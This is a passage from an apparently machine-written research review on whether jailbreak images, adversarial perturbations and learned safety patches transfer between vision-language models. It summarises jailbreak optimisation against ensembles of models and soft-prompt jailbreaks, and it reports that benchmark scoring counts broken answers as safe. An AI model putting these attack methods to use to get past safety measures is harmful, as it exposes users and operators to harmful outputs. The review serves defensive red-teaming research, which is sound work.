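These models are far more alike than any two in the patch tests, yet the rise on the models with extra data was only about a third to three fifths of the rise on the source. Longer training also weakened the image's effect, which was strongest on copies trained for 1.25 or 1.5 passes and small after three. Schaeffer and colleagues saw scores vary by around 10 points from random sampling alone, so the remaining rise of about 10 points may be due to sampling too.

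The two-stage model is the most surprising case because it starts from the same parts. It follows LLaVA's two-stage procedure, so its connector has already changed before the language model starts to train. In one-stage training, both train together from the start. Schaeffer and colleagues take this failure to transfer as strong evidence that the way image features enter the language model is critical for transfer. Two-stage training normally also involves extra caption data, but extra data did not prevent transfer in the other models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* later traced the failures to the connector too.

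Finally, they attacked groups of these near-identical models. They held out one of the nine as the target and optimised an image against one, two or eight of the others. Transfer improved with the size of the group, and with eight source models the harm score on the target came close to its maximum. The exception was again the two-stage model, which resisted even an image that worked on all eight others.

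Shared components and training clearly matter, but models must be very similar for a jailbreak to transfer. Sharing an encoder or a language model is not enough. A jailbreak can fail to transfer even between models with all the same components if their connectors were trained differently.

The results from Schaeffer and colleagues may not apply directly to safety patches, for two reasons. A jailbreak image has to make the target write a useful answer to a harmful request, while a patch only has to make it refuse, which takes a shorter reply that the model was often already close to giving. Schaeffer and colleagues also say that they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks and that they don't claim transferable jailbreaks are impossible. Still, their results suggest that a patch is unlikely to transfer from LLaVA to an otherwise different model just because the two share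 one component.

### What a shared encoder can do

A shared encoder does help with the less demanding goal of making a model describe a picture wrongly. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) built several versions of LLaVA with the same language model and tuning but different encoders. They perturbed photographs to degrade one version's captions, then gave those photographs to the other versions.

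The version with ordinary CLIP is the most informative target, because it is the most fragile. Its captions scored 126.49 on unmodified photographs, on a scale that measures agreement with captions written by people. Its score under attacks with a limit of 8/255 depended heavily on where the attack came from:

- 1.95 for attacks made on the same version;
- 44.90 for attacks made on a version with FARE, a copy of CLIP that its developers fine-tuned to resist perturbations;
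- 111.79 and 113.79 for attacks made on versions with AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, two robust encoders that do not descend from CLIP's weights.

All the models used the same language model, but this helped the attacks transfer very little. A shared origin in CLIP made a large difference for attacks from FARE to ordinary CLIP. Attacks in the opposite direction barely worked, possibly because FARE was trained to resist perturbations.

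These attacks succeed if the caption gets worse in any way, so scrambling the encoder's output may be enough. Schaeffer and colleagues' attacks had to produce a particular kind of reply, which also depends on the connector and the language model. That probably explains why a shared encoder helped transfer in the captioning study but not in theirs. Safety patches are closer to the attacks Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

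*Revisiting CroPA* (2025) reports that attacks aimed at a particular output transfer notably better between models with similar encoders, and gives BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP as an example. But InstructBLIP is a tuned version of BLIP-2 and also inherits its Q-Former, the connector that Schaeffer and colleagues consider critical.

Related encoders can also develop different features. Qwen-VL's encoder began as an open reproduction of CLIP, but in *VEAttack*, attacks made on the encoders of Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2 hardly transferred to other models. The paper finds that these encoders' features differ greatly from those of standard encoders such as CLIP. A model's published list of components may therefore overstate its similarity to other models.

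Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, measured how further training of image classifiers affects the transfer of attacks between them. They made 352 classifiers from 21 publicly available networks and tested about 20,000 pairs in which both classifiers came from the same network. Attacks transferred very well to classifiers that kept the original network frozen and trained only new final layers, and much less well to classifiers in which every weight was trained further. LLaVA's encoder stays frozen, so it should keep CLIP's weaknesses, but training changes the language model behind it, which is far larger than a few final layers.

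Other studies also find that attacks are more likely to transfer between related models, though transfer isn't guaranteed. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) finds that attacks transfer more often between encoders of different sizes from the same pretraining family, but still inconsistently. With text, *One Leak Away* (2025) finds moderate but consistent transfer among five models tuned from the same Llama 2 chat model on different data.

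*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) gives a reason why a shared encoder alone doesn't determine whether a perturbation transfers. Different encoders weight different regions of the same image, and the regions that matter most to an encoder often differ from those LLaVA relies on to write its answer. A perturbation could therefore strongly affect a shared encoder but miss the regions the language model uses.

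### Shared data without shared weights

Models with a common ancestor share starting weights as well as data. To tell which matters for transfer, one needs networks trained separately, some on the same data and some on different data.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* describes an early experiment of this kind. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves. They trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and one on the second, then made small changes to test images until one of the networks misread all of them.

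The smallest changes that fooled the first network caused an error rate of 26.2% on the other network trained on the same half of the data and 5.9% on the network trained on the other half. Random noise of similar strength caused about 2.5%. Enlarging the changes raised the error rates to 98% and 43%, while noise still caused under 3%.

So attacks can transfer between networks that have no training images and no starting weights in common, though less well. The network from the other half had the same design as the source and the network from the same half didn't, so sharing data mattered more here than sharing a design. (The pattern was weaker for attacks made on the differently sized network. Before enlargement, these caused 6.25% errors on the network from the same half and 5.1% on the one from the other half.)

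In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), two linear classifiers that learned to tell 3s from 7s on different subsets of MNIST ended up with similar weights, so similar changes should fool both. The subsets contain the same kind of digits in the same styles, so Ilyas and colleagues would expect them to teach similar fragile features.

*Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* (2021) goes further, with classifiers that learned entirely different categories. The source and target models trained on parts of ImageNet with no class in common. The attacker wanted the targets to answer "large vehicle", a class that the source had never learned, and so pushed the images towards a related class that the source did know. The stronger of two attacks had these average effects on six target models:

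- pushing towards "train" caused errors on 60.8% of images, and 44.8% came out as "large vehicle";
- pushing towards "boat" caused errors on 48.0%, but only 6.3% came out as "large vehicle".

Errors were common in both cases, but the intended answer was common only when the source model had learned a class that looks similar to it. If the same is true of patches, a patch could disrupt many models, but a refusal would transfer only if the two models had learned something similar about when to refuse.

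### Separating components from data

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to separate these factors. A deepfake detector is a classifier that labels a picture of a person as real or manipulated. Mamede and colleagues trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (on everyday objects or on face recognition) and five sets of manipulated images. They then attacked each detector in two ways and tested the resulting adversarial images on all the others.

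The table gives the rise in attack success, in percentage points, when source and target share one factor and the others stay fixed. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks, and CW-EOT searches for changes that still work after small rotations, shifts and noise.

| Shared factor | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| exact network design | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| kind of pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
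| broad type of network only | 3.73 | 7.12 |

For comparison, the average success rate across all pairs was 7.21% with AutoAttack and 19.52% with CW-EOT, so most of these gains are large.

The training data figures are the most useful here because shared starting weights cannot explain them. Two detectors with the same design, pretraining and data would be the same detector, so any pair that shares data must differ in design or pretraining, and therefore did not start from the same weights. Sharing data still added 19 points with CW-EOT, but only 3 with AutoAttack.

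The importance of training data evidently depends on the attack. A safety patch has to work on many inputs, which arguably makes it more like CW-EOT, whose changes must survive small alterations to the picture. If so, shared training data could matter quite a lot for patches, even between models that share no weights. The analogy is loose because each of these attacks changes a single picture.

"Different data" also meant a different kind of forgery, such as swapped faces instead of wholly generated ones. Detectors trained on different data therefore relied on different clues, a bigger difference than that between two halves of MNIST. Mamede and colleagues also trained each combination only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs.

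Models can also be more vulnerable to attack than the low average transfer suggests. When Mamede and colleagues picked the most effective source and attack for each picture, and excluded sources with the target's design or its full training data, 64.48% of attacks still succeeded. Many of the remaining sources shared the target's pretraining, though. A defender with a single fixed patch can't choose the best source for each picture, so the averages better indicate how a patch would perform.

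Training methods can also make unrelated networks alike in ways that a record of their weights and datasets would not show. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares ordinary classifiers with classifiers trained on attacked images to make them more robust. The robust classifiers were sensitive to similar changes, even across different designs, and attacks transferred much better among them than among ordinary classifiers.

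### Do the patch results follow the family tree?

DAVSP's results roughly fit the view that perturbations transfer because models share components and training data. On both MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, its patch stopped a larger share of the attacks that got past the safety text on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the source model's closest relative, than on Qwen2-VL or DeepSeek-VL. But only 22 attacks got past the text on LLaVA-1.5-7B in the two tests combined, and the attacks that get past it may be harder to stop on some models than on others.

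UniGuard's results don't fit the view as well. Its source model, LLaVA-1.5, has the same language model as MiniGPT-4 and the Vicuna version of InstructBLIP, but a different encoder from both. It shares more training data with InstructBLIP, so if the view is right, InstructBLIP should benefit at least as much as MiniGPT-4. UniGuard did better on MiniGPT-4. This is only weak evidence against the view, because there are doubts about whether the attack worked on MiniGPT-4 at all.

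The suffix that Zhou and colleagues trained on Llama-2 provides mixed evidence for this view. One of their target models, Vicuna, is closely related to Llama-2 because it is a fine-tuned Llama. On JailbreakBench, the suffix prevented a smaller share of PAIR's successes on Vicuna than on either GPT model, but on HarmBench it prevented a larger share.

ESIII could be the hardest case to explain on this view. Two of the three models in its transfer test, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen-VL-Chat, have different language models, and their image encoders were trained in a similar way but differ in weights and size. If the learned image really accounts for most of the effect on both models, shared components can't be the reason. Shared training data might be, but only in the broad sense that both encoders learned from captioned pictures collected from the web.

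## The view that the learned content of the patch does little of the work

A sceptic could argue that almost any disturbance of the image would protect the target model about as well as the optimised patch does. If so, there is no learned effect to transfer, and nothing for shared features, representations or components to explain. Those three explanations all assume that the target responds to what the optimiser put into the patch.

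A patch could appear to transfer between models for two reasons that have little to do with its learned content. Jailbreak images that an optimiser has tuned pixel by pixel are fragile, so adding anything to them may break them. A patch may also make the model worse at seeing, reading and answering, and most tests count a broken answer as safe. Either effect could occur on many models, whichever model the patch came from.

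### Simple filters as a comparison

Oh and colleagues compared UniGuard with three image filters that know nothing about safety. One averages each pixel with its neighbours in a 3 × 3 block, one compresses the image heavily, and one (DiffPure) adds noise and then cleans the image with an image-generating model. Against the strong attack images, the attack success rates were, in percent:

| Defence | LLaVA-1.5 (source) | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP |
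|---|---|---|---|
| none | 81.61 | 37.20 | 59.80 |
| blur | 39.03 | 38.92 | 69.31 |
| compression | 37.70 | 35.21 | 69.22 |
| DiffPure | 40.42 | 41.32 | 68.31 |
| image patch alone, limit 32/255 | 53.67 | – | – |
| image patch alone, limit 64/255 | 38.78 | – | – |

On its source model, the learned patch does no better than a blur at the larger size and clearly worse at the smaller size, which Oh and colleagues recommend.

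The full UniGuard does better, at 25.17%, but it also includes the learned suffix, and nobody combined that suffix with a blur. The suffix alone prevented 31% of otherwise successful attacks. If it also prevented 31% of the attacks that still succeed after a blur, the two together would leave roughly 27%, close to UniGuard's result. The tables also omit random noise of the same size as the patch, which would be the most direct comparison.

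### Why noise undoes an optimised image

The attacker's loss is low for images that are likely to make the model give the harmful reply. For ordinary photographs, the loss is high and changes fairly little when the image is altered slightly. The optimiser lowers the loss over many steps until it reaches a small region of images where the loss is low. From there, a step in nearly any direction raises the loss, so even a random change to the image weakens the attack.

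In symbols, let x* be the attack image and n random noise with standard deviation σ in every colour value. Then, for small noise,

average of L(x* + n) ≈ L(x*) + (σ²/2) · Σ cᵢ

where cᵢ is the curvature of the loss along colour value i, meaning how fast the slope changes as that value changes. The slope itself drops out because noise is as likely to go up it as down. At the bottom of a pit the curvatures are positive, so they add up. A 336 × 336 image has 338,688 colour values. With σ = 0.1 (a tenth of the colour range), an average curvature of only 0.001 raises the loss by about 1.7, which makes the harmful reply roughly five times less likely.

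A patch trained on some other model can have the same effect. It only has to point in a direction unrelated to the attack.

Without curvature, noise would do very little. In the linear example with 10,000 weak features, random noise typically shifted a score by about 0.03, far too little to undo an attack that had shifted it by 3.1. (A blur would help even there, since averaging nine neighbouring values with unrelated signs shrinks them to about a third of their size.)

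Tests with random noise support this view. *SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) runs a model on an image and nine noisy copies of it, sorts the ten replies into two groups by meaning, and answers from the larger group. On a subset of MM-SafetyBench requests paired with an optimised attack image, the attack success rate fell from 58.8% to 30.9% at a noise level of 0.10 and to 25.8% at 0.30. The voting presumably accounts for some of the drop. Su and colleagues found that the attack images transferred poorly between models, so they made one for each model they tested.

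Optimised text is fragile too. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that altering 10% of the characters in a suffix found by GCG can push its success rate below 1%.

### Noise needs a working attack to break

The MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP results in the UniGuard comparison are a problem for this mechanism. On MiniGPT-4, the filters change the attack success rate by only a few points in either direction, and on InstructBLIP, all three raise it by more than eight points. The attack images may have had little effect on MiniGPT-4 even without the filters, which would leave the filters little to disrupt.

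Noise isn't protective in itself, either. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, added random noise to ordinary images with no attack in them, using the same kind of toxic sentence openings and the same classifier as the UniGuard tests. The share of toxic replies went up on all three models:

- from 50.5% to 57.2% on InternVL2-8B;
- from 57.7% to 60.1% on LLaVA-1.5-7B;
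- from 34.8% to 44.1% on MiniGPT-4.

The fragility of the attacks therefore explains much of UniGuard's success on its source model but very little of its success elsewhere. The full defence lowered MiniGPT-4's rate to 24.98%, and no filter came close to that. A sceptic can still credit the safety text, since Oh and colleagues didn't test the image patch alone on that model, but that argument is separate from the one about fragile attacks.

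### Damage that looks like safety

The second mechanism doesn't require an optimised attack. MM-SafetyBench and FigStep put much of the harmful request in the image as typed words. A layer of coloured noise over the image makes those words harder to read, and a model can't follow them if it can't read them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the three image defences on ordinary tasks as well as on attacks, and gave all of them the same handwritten safety text. MM-Vet includes a separate score for reading text in images. Higher is better in every column:

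| Model and defence | MM-Vet total | MM-Vet reading | FigStep resistance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, none | 39.24 | 32.26 | 43.00 |
| safety text alone | 38.66 | 34.76 | 44.20 |
| text + UniGuard patch | 29.87 | 25.28 | 46.80 |
| text + ESIII patch | 37.63 | 30.38 | 70.80 |
| text + DAVSP border | 39.07 | 35.85 | 84.20 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, none | 63.22 | 67.55 | 73.60 |
| safety text alone | 61.44 | 65.17 | 96.80 |
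| text + UniGuard patch | 31.95 | 37.62 | 98.00 |
| text + ESIII patch | 55.93 | 57.45 | 98.20 |
| text + DAVSP border | 61.61 | 62.19 | 99.20 |

UniGuard on Qwen2-VL fits the sceptic's account well. Its patch removes about half of the model's general ability, and the 98% resistance rate is barely higher than with the text alone. The resistance rate by itself would give a misleadingly good impression of the defence.

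The LLaVA results fit this explanation much less well. UniGuard damages that model's reading the most but raises its resistance by only 2.6 points over the text, while DAVSP raises it by 40 points and leaves reading slightly better than before. If damage were the main cause of resistance, UniGuard should raise it more than DAVSP does.

The DiffPure results support the same conclusion. In the tests by Oh and colleagues, DiffPure cut LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the question-answering test A-OKVQA from 82.0% to 41.2%, while a blur left accuracy at 80.1%. Yet DiffPure stopped no more of the strong attacks than the blur did.

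Researchers also disagree about how much UniGuard damages a model. Oh and colleagues report an A-OKVQA accuracy of 81.8% with the learned suffix and 77.2% with the handwritten sentence. They also report little change on MM-Vet at a limit of 32/255, including on LLaVA-1.5-13B. Zhang and colleagues used different safety text, and researchers rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. The actual damage is probably somewhere between the two accounts.

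### How tests score a broken answer

Safety metrics differ in how they treat replies that are neither useful nor refusals. Oh and colleagues used the Perspective API, which detects abusive language. Gibberish contains none, so it counts as a success for the defence.

There are hints that this happened in the UniGuard tests. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and garbled text tends to score high. LLaVA's replies had a perplexity of 21.84 with no defence, 93.2 with the 32/255 image patch alone and 87.6 with the learned suffix alone. Oh and colleagues say that the suffix's odd tokens can prompt "harmless but unexpected responses". But the evidence is weak, because the larger image patch lowered perplexity to 5.04 and a few very strange replies can dominate an average.

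Matching stock phrases has a different weakness. *PrivMark* (Xing, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) alters photographs so that models stop revealing people's age, race and similar traits. Its phrase list counts "cannot determine" as a refusal, which is reasonable when the aim is privacy but doesn't distinguish a model that refuses to answer from one that can no longer recognize what is in the picture.

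Xing and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge and told it to classify gibberish separately. Measured by phrase matching, a rival method called ImageProtector made Qwen2.5-VL refuse 96.6% of questions about people's traits. The rate was 85.5% when Gemini judged the responses. ImageProtector also cut the model's accuracy on unrelated questions about pictures from 63.1% to 31.4%, a drop they attribute to indiscriminate refusal.

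Model judges that check only for harm also count broken answers as successes. Hao and colleagues used one that marks each reply as harmful or harmless. If the defended model misreads a typed request for a weapon and describes the background instead, the reply is harmless and counts as a success for the defence. The Claude-based score that Schaeffer and colleagues used for jailbreaks has the same flaw, and would give a perfect result to a patch that turns every reply into nonsense.

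A low utility score doesn't prove that a model sees worse, though. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, told three models to decline whenever an answer was uncertain or not visible. The models then declined many questions that they had answered about the same images without the instruction. To find out whether they had lost the visual information, Gupta and Chakraborty corrupted each image and measured the change in the score of the first word of the reply:

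V = z(original image) − z(corrupted image)

Here z is the score the model gives that word before scores are converted to probabilities. V stayed clearly above zero even when the models declined to answer, so the picture was still influencing the reply. Suppressing the internal direction associated with refusal restored many answers.

They changed only the instruction, but the same method would work on patches. If suppressing the refusal direction restored correct answers under a patch, the patch would be making the model refuse; if the answers stayed wrong, it would be hiding the image.

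### Attacks with nothing fragile in them

The first objection to this view is that some patches stop attacks that contain no optimised noise. The images in MM-SafetyBench and FigStep are readable to a person and remain so after small disturbances. Yet ESIII's learned image alone stopped most MM-SafetyBench attacks on its source models, while the safety sentences alone stopped few.

Hao and colleagues found the same on VLGuard, a set of harmful requests that appear in images, in text or in both. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, attack success fell from 73.33% to 68.28% with the sentences alone and to 13.63% with the learned image alone. On Qwen-VL-Chat, it fell from 56.81% to 55.97% with the sentences and to 6.55% with the image.

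Another test used 520 harmful requests written as plain text. These attacks don't rely on a fragile image that could be disrupted or on text in a picture that the model could misread, yet ESIII cut their success rate on LLaVA from 40.15% to 2.60%, with similar falls on the other two models. This test is weaker evidence for the learned image because it doesn't separate the image's effect from that of the safety sentences.

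Against optimised attack images, ESIII lowered the attack success rate on LLaVA from 62.04% to 1.37%. Blurring achieved a much smaller reduction in the UniGuard tests, although the two studies used different judges. Hao and colleagues suggest that laying one image over another may disrupt the attack, so this result is the weakest evidence of what the patch has learned.

Damage to the model's abilities is also an unlikely explanation for ESIII's effect. Hao and colleagues tested LLaVA on 1,800 harmless questions that other researchers had built by the same procedure as MM-SafetyBench. It gave acceptable answers to 91.36% of them with ESIII and 95.59% without it. A model that had lost the ability to read or to answer would do far worse. ESIII also barely changed MM-Vet totals, which went from 36.8 to 38.1 on LLaVA, from 14.8 to 14.6 on MiniGPT4-v2 and from 47.9 to 48.9 on Qwen-VL-Chat.

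Zhang and colleagues measured a loss of about seven points for ESIII on Qwen2-VL, which is harder to dismiss, and Hao and colleagues accept that their patch may hurt tasks that depend on tiny objects or fine detail. Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain a fall in attack success from 78% to 10%.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from source models. The exception is ESIII's cross-model test on MM-SafetyBench, where Hao and colleagues report that the models still resisted attacks and gave acceptable answers. If their heat maps confirm this, neither broken attacks nor damaged models can explain that transfer.

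### Learned pixels against random pixels

If the learned content of a patch made no difference, random pixels in its place should protect a model equally well. Zhang and colleagues tested this once, on DAVSP's source model. They took 100 requests from MM-SafetyBench and optimised the images to attack LLaVA-1.5-13B. Their method randomly resizes the image during optimisation, which should make the attack images less fragile than usual. The model resisted 93 attacks with the learned border and 81 with a border of random pixels.

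The random border's score of 81 is weak evidence for this view because both versions also included the safety text, which by itself gives this model a resistance of 82% to 94% on the ordinary versions of MM-SafetyBench. Without a figure for the text alone, or for no defence, on the optimised images, we can't tell how much the random border contributed. The 12-point gap between the two borders is better evidence, and it favours the learned one. With 100 requests, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 21 points.

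Another experiment gives stronger evidence that the learned content matters. Training a border of the same size only on the model's replies, without the term that acts on the model's internal state, lowered FigStep resistance from 84.20% to 67.00%. Both borders shrink the photograph by the same amount and fill the same frame, so the difference must come from the content of the pixels.

Those two experiments are again limited to the source model. For target models, the best comparison comes from privacy research. Xing and colleagues learned changes to photographs on LLaVA-1.5 and applied them to seven other models, alongside random noise with the same size limit. The scores give the percentage reduction in words that reveal a person's traits when a model describes a photograph:

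| Target model | Random noise | Learned change | Noise as a share of the learned effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 7.0 | 42.9 | 16% |
| GLM-4V | 13.5 | 37.7 | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 13.2 | 20.3 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 44.9 | 56.6 | 79% |
| InstructBLIP | 11.6 | 13.9 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.4 | 24.0 | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.1 | 5.7 | none |

The learned change beats noise on every model, so the learned content does contribute something, at least for this task. But on four of the seven models, noise alone produces about two thirds of the effect or more. Without the noise column, Qwen2.5-VL would look like the best case of transfer in the table, but the learned content adds only 11.7 points there, compared with 35.9 on InternVL3.

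These results don't carry over directly to safety patches. Xing and colleagues optimise a separate change for each photograph, although the starting points are nearly identical. A model also only has to leave out a few words to score well, and noise can cause that by hiding a face. A safety patch has to change how the model responds to a harmful request.

There is much less evidence about safety patches on target models. Oh and colleagues list a random perturbation among the defences they charted for MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP under the mild attacks, but their tables give no figures for it. The transfer tests of ESIII and DAVSP have no comparison with random pixels. This matters most for DAVSP, whose border added about half a point on average to the safety text on its targets. Any border shrinks the photograph inside it, which makes typed words a little harder to read, and that alone might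 produce so small a gain.

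## Why text changes transfer where image changes often fail

The suffix that Zhou and colleagues trained on Llama-2 gave GPT-4 at least some protection, while DAVSP's learned border did very little for its target models. The contrast is clearer for attacks. Text jailbreaks often transfer between language models, but Schaeffer and colleagues could hardly get an image jailbreak to transfer.

The four explanations make different predictions about which changes transfer. If models share fragile visual patterns, image changes should transfer. If their representations converge, both text and image changes should. If transfer depends on shared parts, a text change should work on models with the same language model, and an image change should work on models that also share an encoder and a connector. If the learned content has little effect, only text that a model can read as an instruction should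 transfer.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* offers one explanation for the difference. Isha Gupta wrote it with Schaeffer and three others, partly to explain Schaeffer's own negative results. They argue that a change to the input can transfer because every model receives the same input, but a change to a model's internal state can transfer only if the two models' internal coordinates line up. On this view, text counts as input, while an image works more like a change to the internal state because each model has its own projector.

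### Two networks that compute the same function

The argument starts with a proof about two very simple networks. The first turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and computes one output from it with a list of weights w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

The second network holds the same information in different coordinates. Its representation is Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is any invertible matrix, and its weights are Qᵀw. The two matrices cancel, so the output is the same for every x:

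(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

Now add δ to the input. The networks agree on every input, so they agree on x + δ too, and the change has exactly the same effect on both. If δ goes into the representation instead, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by

(Qᵀw) · δ = w · (Qδ)

These are equal for every δ only if wᵀQ = wᵀ, though they can match by chance for a particular δ. Since the second network's weights are Qᵀw, the condition means that both networks apply the same weights to their representations.

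The toy models A and B show the problem in two dimensions. A represents a knife as (2, 1), and B, which is A rotated by 90 degrees, represents it as (−1, 2). If A scores danger by its first coordinate and B by its second, both give the knife a score of 2. Adding (1, 0) to A's representation raises the score to 3, but adding it to B's gives (0, 2), which still scores 2.

Real networks have the same freedom. Murphy and Brostow point out that one can change the coordinates at any layer and undo the change in the next layer without affecting the output. Moving an internal change between models therefore requires translating it. *PRISM* (2026), a study of language models that call software tools, does this by learning a linear map from a smaller model's internal states to those of a larger model in the same family, using only harmless inputs.

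### How much survives a random rotation

Of all changes with length ε, the one that moves the first network's output most points along w. It is δ = εw/‖w‖, and it moves the output by ε‖w‖. When the same δ goes into the second network, the fraction of the effect that survives is

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. Gupta and colleagues take Q to be a random rotation or reflection, so that Qw points in a random direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, which makes R close to zero:

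- the average size of R is about √(2/(πH));
- the chance that its size reaches t is at most 2·exp(−(H − 1)t²/2).

With 4,096 dimensions, a common width for a language model, the average size of R is about 0.012, and the chance that it reaches 0.1 is below 3 in a billion. R is as likely to be negative as positive, so a copied safety change would make the second network less safe half the time.

In the linear example with 10,000 weak features, the best patch raised the source model's score by 3.1. An internal change of that strength, copied into a model with randomly rotated coordinates, would typically raise or lower the score by about 0.04, hardly more than random noise did in the same example.

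The average size of the effect falls more slowly than exponentially with the number of dimensions, although Gupta and colleagues write that the fall is exponential. Their own formula gives an average of 0.025 at 1,024 dimensions and 0.012 at 4,096, so four times the dimensions only halve it. The chance of strong transfer does fall exponentially. Over the same range, the bound on the chance of reaching 0.1 drops from 1.2% to under 3 in a billion.

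A random rotation is also a pessimistic assumption, because one can estimate the rotation between two real models. When Murphy and Brostow rotated their word directions from one language model into another, the directions had 92% of the effect that the best linear map achieved.

### Changes inside classifiers and language models

To test the idea on real networks, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, varying only the random seed. All reached about 95% accuracy. The researchers took 20 images from one class and optimised a single change that would make a classifier assign them all to another chosen class. They made this change either to the pixels or to the representation at one of four inner layers.

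The pixel changes worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers not used in the optimisation. The inner changes worked far less well on them, although some made at layer 1 transferred a little, perhaps because the networks have not diverged much by that layer. Optimising against seven classifiers at once didn't help.

These classifiers had the same design and the same training images, so sharing both is not enough to make an internal change transfer. The pixel result is less impressive because the changes may have been very large. The limits on their size ran from 0.25 to 1.0, and if these refer to colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the loosest limit lets the optimiser replace the whole image, for example with a clear picture of a cat that any classifier would recognise.

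For language models, the researchers used soft prompts. A soft prompt is a list of learned vectors, here 80, placed before the request where word vectors would go. These vectors can take values that no word produces. The researchers trained soft prompts to jailbreak eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, then tried each one on the other models of the same width. The prompts almost never jailbroke those other models.

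The optimisation was unstable, so some prompts were weak even on their source model, but the strong ones didn't transfer either. A bigger gap is that the paper didn't test text strings on the same eight models. It cites an earlier study in which strings made on Vicuna raised harmful compliance by around 24% on four proprietary models.

Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, provide a better-matched comparison on a harmless task. The model has to complete facts such as "Dante was born in ___", and a learned prompt indicates which kind of fact to supply. They learned the prompt either as text or as vectors. The table shows accuracy in percent for prompts learned on BERT-base, an early language model, beside prompts learned on the target model itself:

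| Target model | Text from BERT | Text from the target | Vectors from BERT | Vectors from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 32.31 | 39.63 | 2.27 | 46.17 |
| BART-base | 28.98 | 39.63 | 1.20 | 44.30 |
| T5-base | 29.26 | 39.59 | 4.17 | 42.08 |
| GPT-2 | 4.70 | 11.36 | 0.01 | 40.57 |
| DistilBERT | 15.75 | 29.79 | 11.89 | 46.41 |

Vectors beat text on every model when trained on that model, but they lose nearly all their effect when moved to another. DistilBERT is a partial exception, and it is a compressed copy of BERT whose word vectors were initialized from BERT's. Text keeps much more of its effect when transferred, but it may do little more than indicate what kind of answer to give, since always giving the most common answer for each kind of fact would score 26.91%.

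If mismatched coordinates ruin the vectors, translating the vectors should help. Wu, Wu and Mou (2023) tried this on the same task in *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer*. They described each vector by its similarity to 8,192 words that both models know, then searched the target model for vectors with the same similarities. Vectors from RoBERTa-base scored 0.12% on BERT-base when copied directly and 31.33% after translation, compared with 50.56% for vectors trained on BERT-base itself. From BERT-base to RoBERTa-base, translation raised the score from 0.11% to 17.68%, compared with 46.24% for vectors trained on RoBERTa-base.

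Coordinates therefore account for much, but not all, of the failure. Wu and colleagues suggest that a learned prompt also contains information specific to its source model, since many different sets of vectors can do the same job. They found that vectors from larger source models transferred worse.

### A similarity score of 0.99 without transfer

Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved copies during training, which gave 13 models including the original. Many soft prompts worked as well on the other models as on the one they were trained on.

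They then measured the similarity of the models' internal states on 100 passages of web text, using centered kernel alignment (CKA) and average cosine similarity, a simpler score that compares two models' states number by number.

| Pairs of models | Cosine similarity | CKA | Do soft prompts transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine-tuned relatives | above 0.9 | above 0.99 | usually |
| independent models | below 0.05 | from about 0.4 to 0.99 | almost never |

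Some independent pairs reached a CKA of about 0.99, nearly as high as related pairs, but still showed no transfer. One reason is that CKA ignores rotation, and a vector copied from one model to another fails if their representations are rotated relative to each other.

The high scores may also be an artefact. The formula that Gupta and colleagues print omits the usual first step, which is to subtract each model's average representation. Without this step, anything that all the passages have in common inflates the score. Suppose that every kernel value in two models is 100, give or take 10, and that the variations in one model are unrelated to those in the other. The score is then

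100² / (100² + 10²) = 0.99.

Even with that step, 100 passages would be too few for models this wide, because of the flaw that Gröger and colleagues describe. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation that reduces to H/(H + N + 1) for unrelated random data, where N is the number of items and H the width of both models. With 100 items and 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.98. A corrected version of the measure, which they recommend, scores about zero on such data. (Real representations vary in fewer directions than random numbers do, which is presumably why some of the independent pairs scored only 0.4.)

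The cosine scores are near zero for any two models with unrelated coordinates, even if both group the passages in exactly the same way. A low score is thus a good sign that copying a vector will fail, but it doesn't indicate whether changes to the words will transfer. A measure that ignores rotation makes more sense for that, such as the neighbour score Angell and colleagues used to predict the transfer of text jailbreaks.

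The experiment with 13 related models is consistent with the proof, but near-copies would share weaknesses under almost any explanation of transfer. The translated prompts are better evidence that coordinates matter, because BERT and RoBERTa were trained separately.

### Text strings and images in multimodal models

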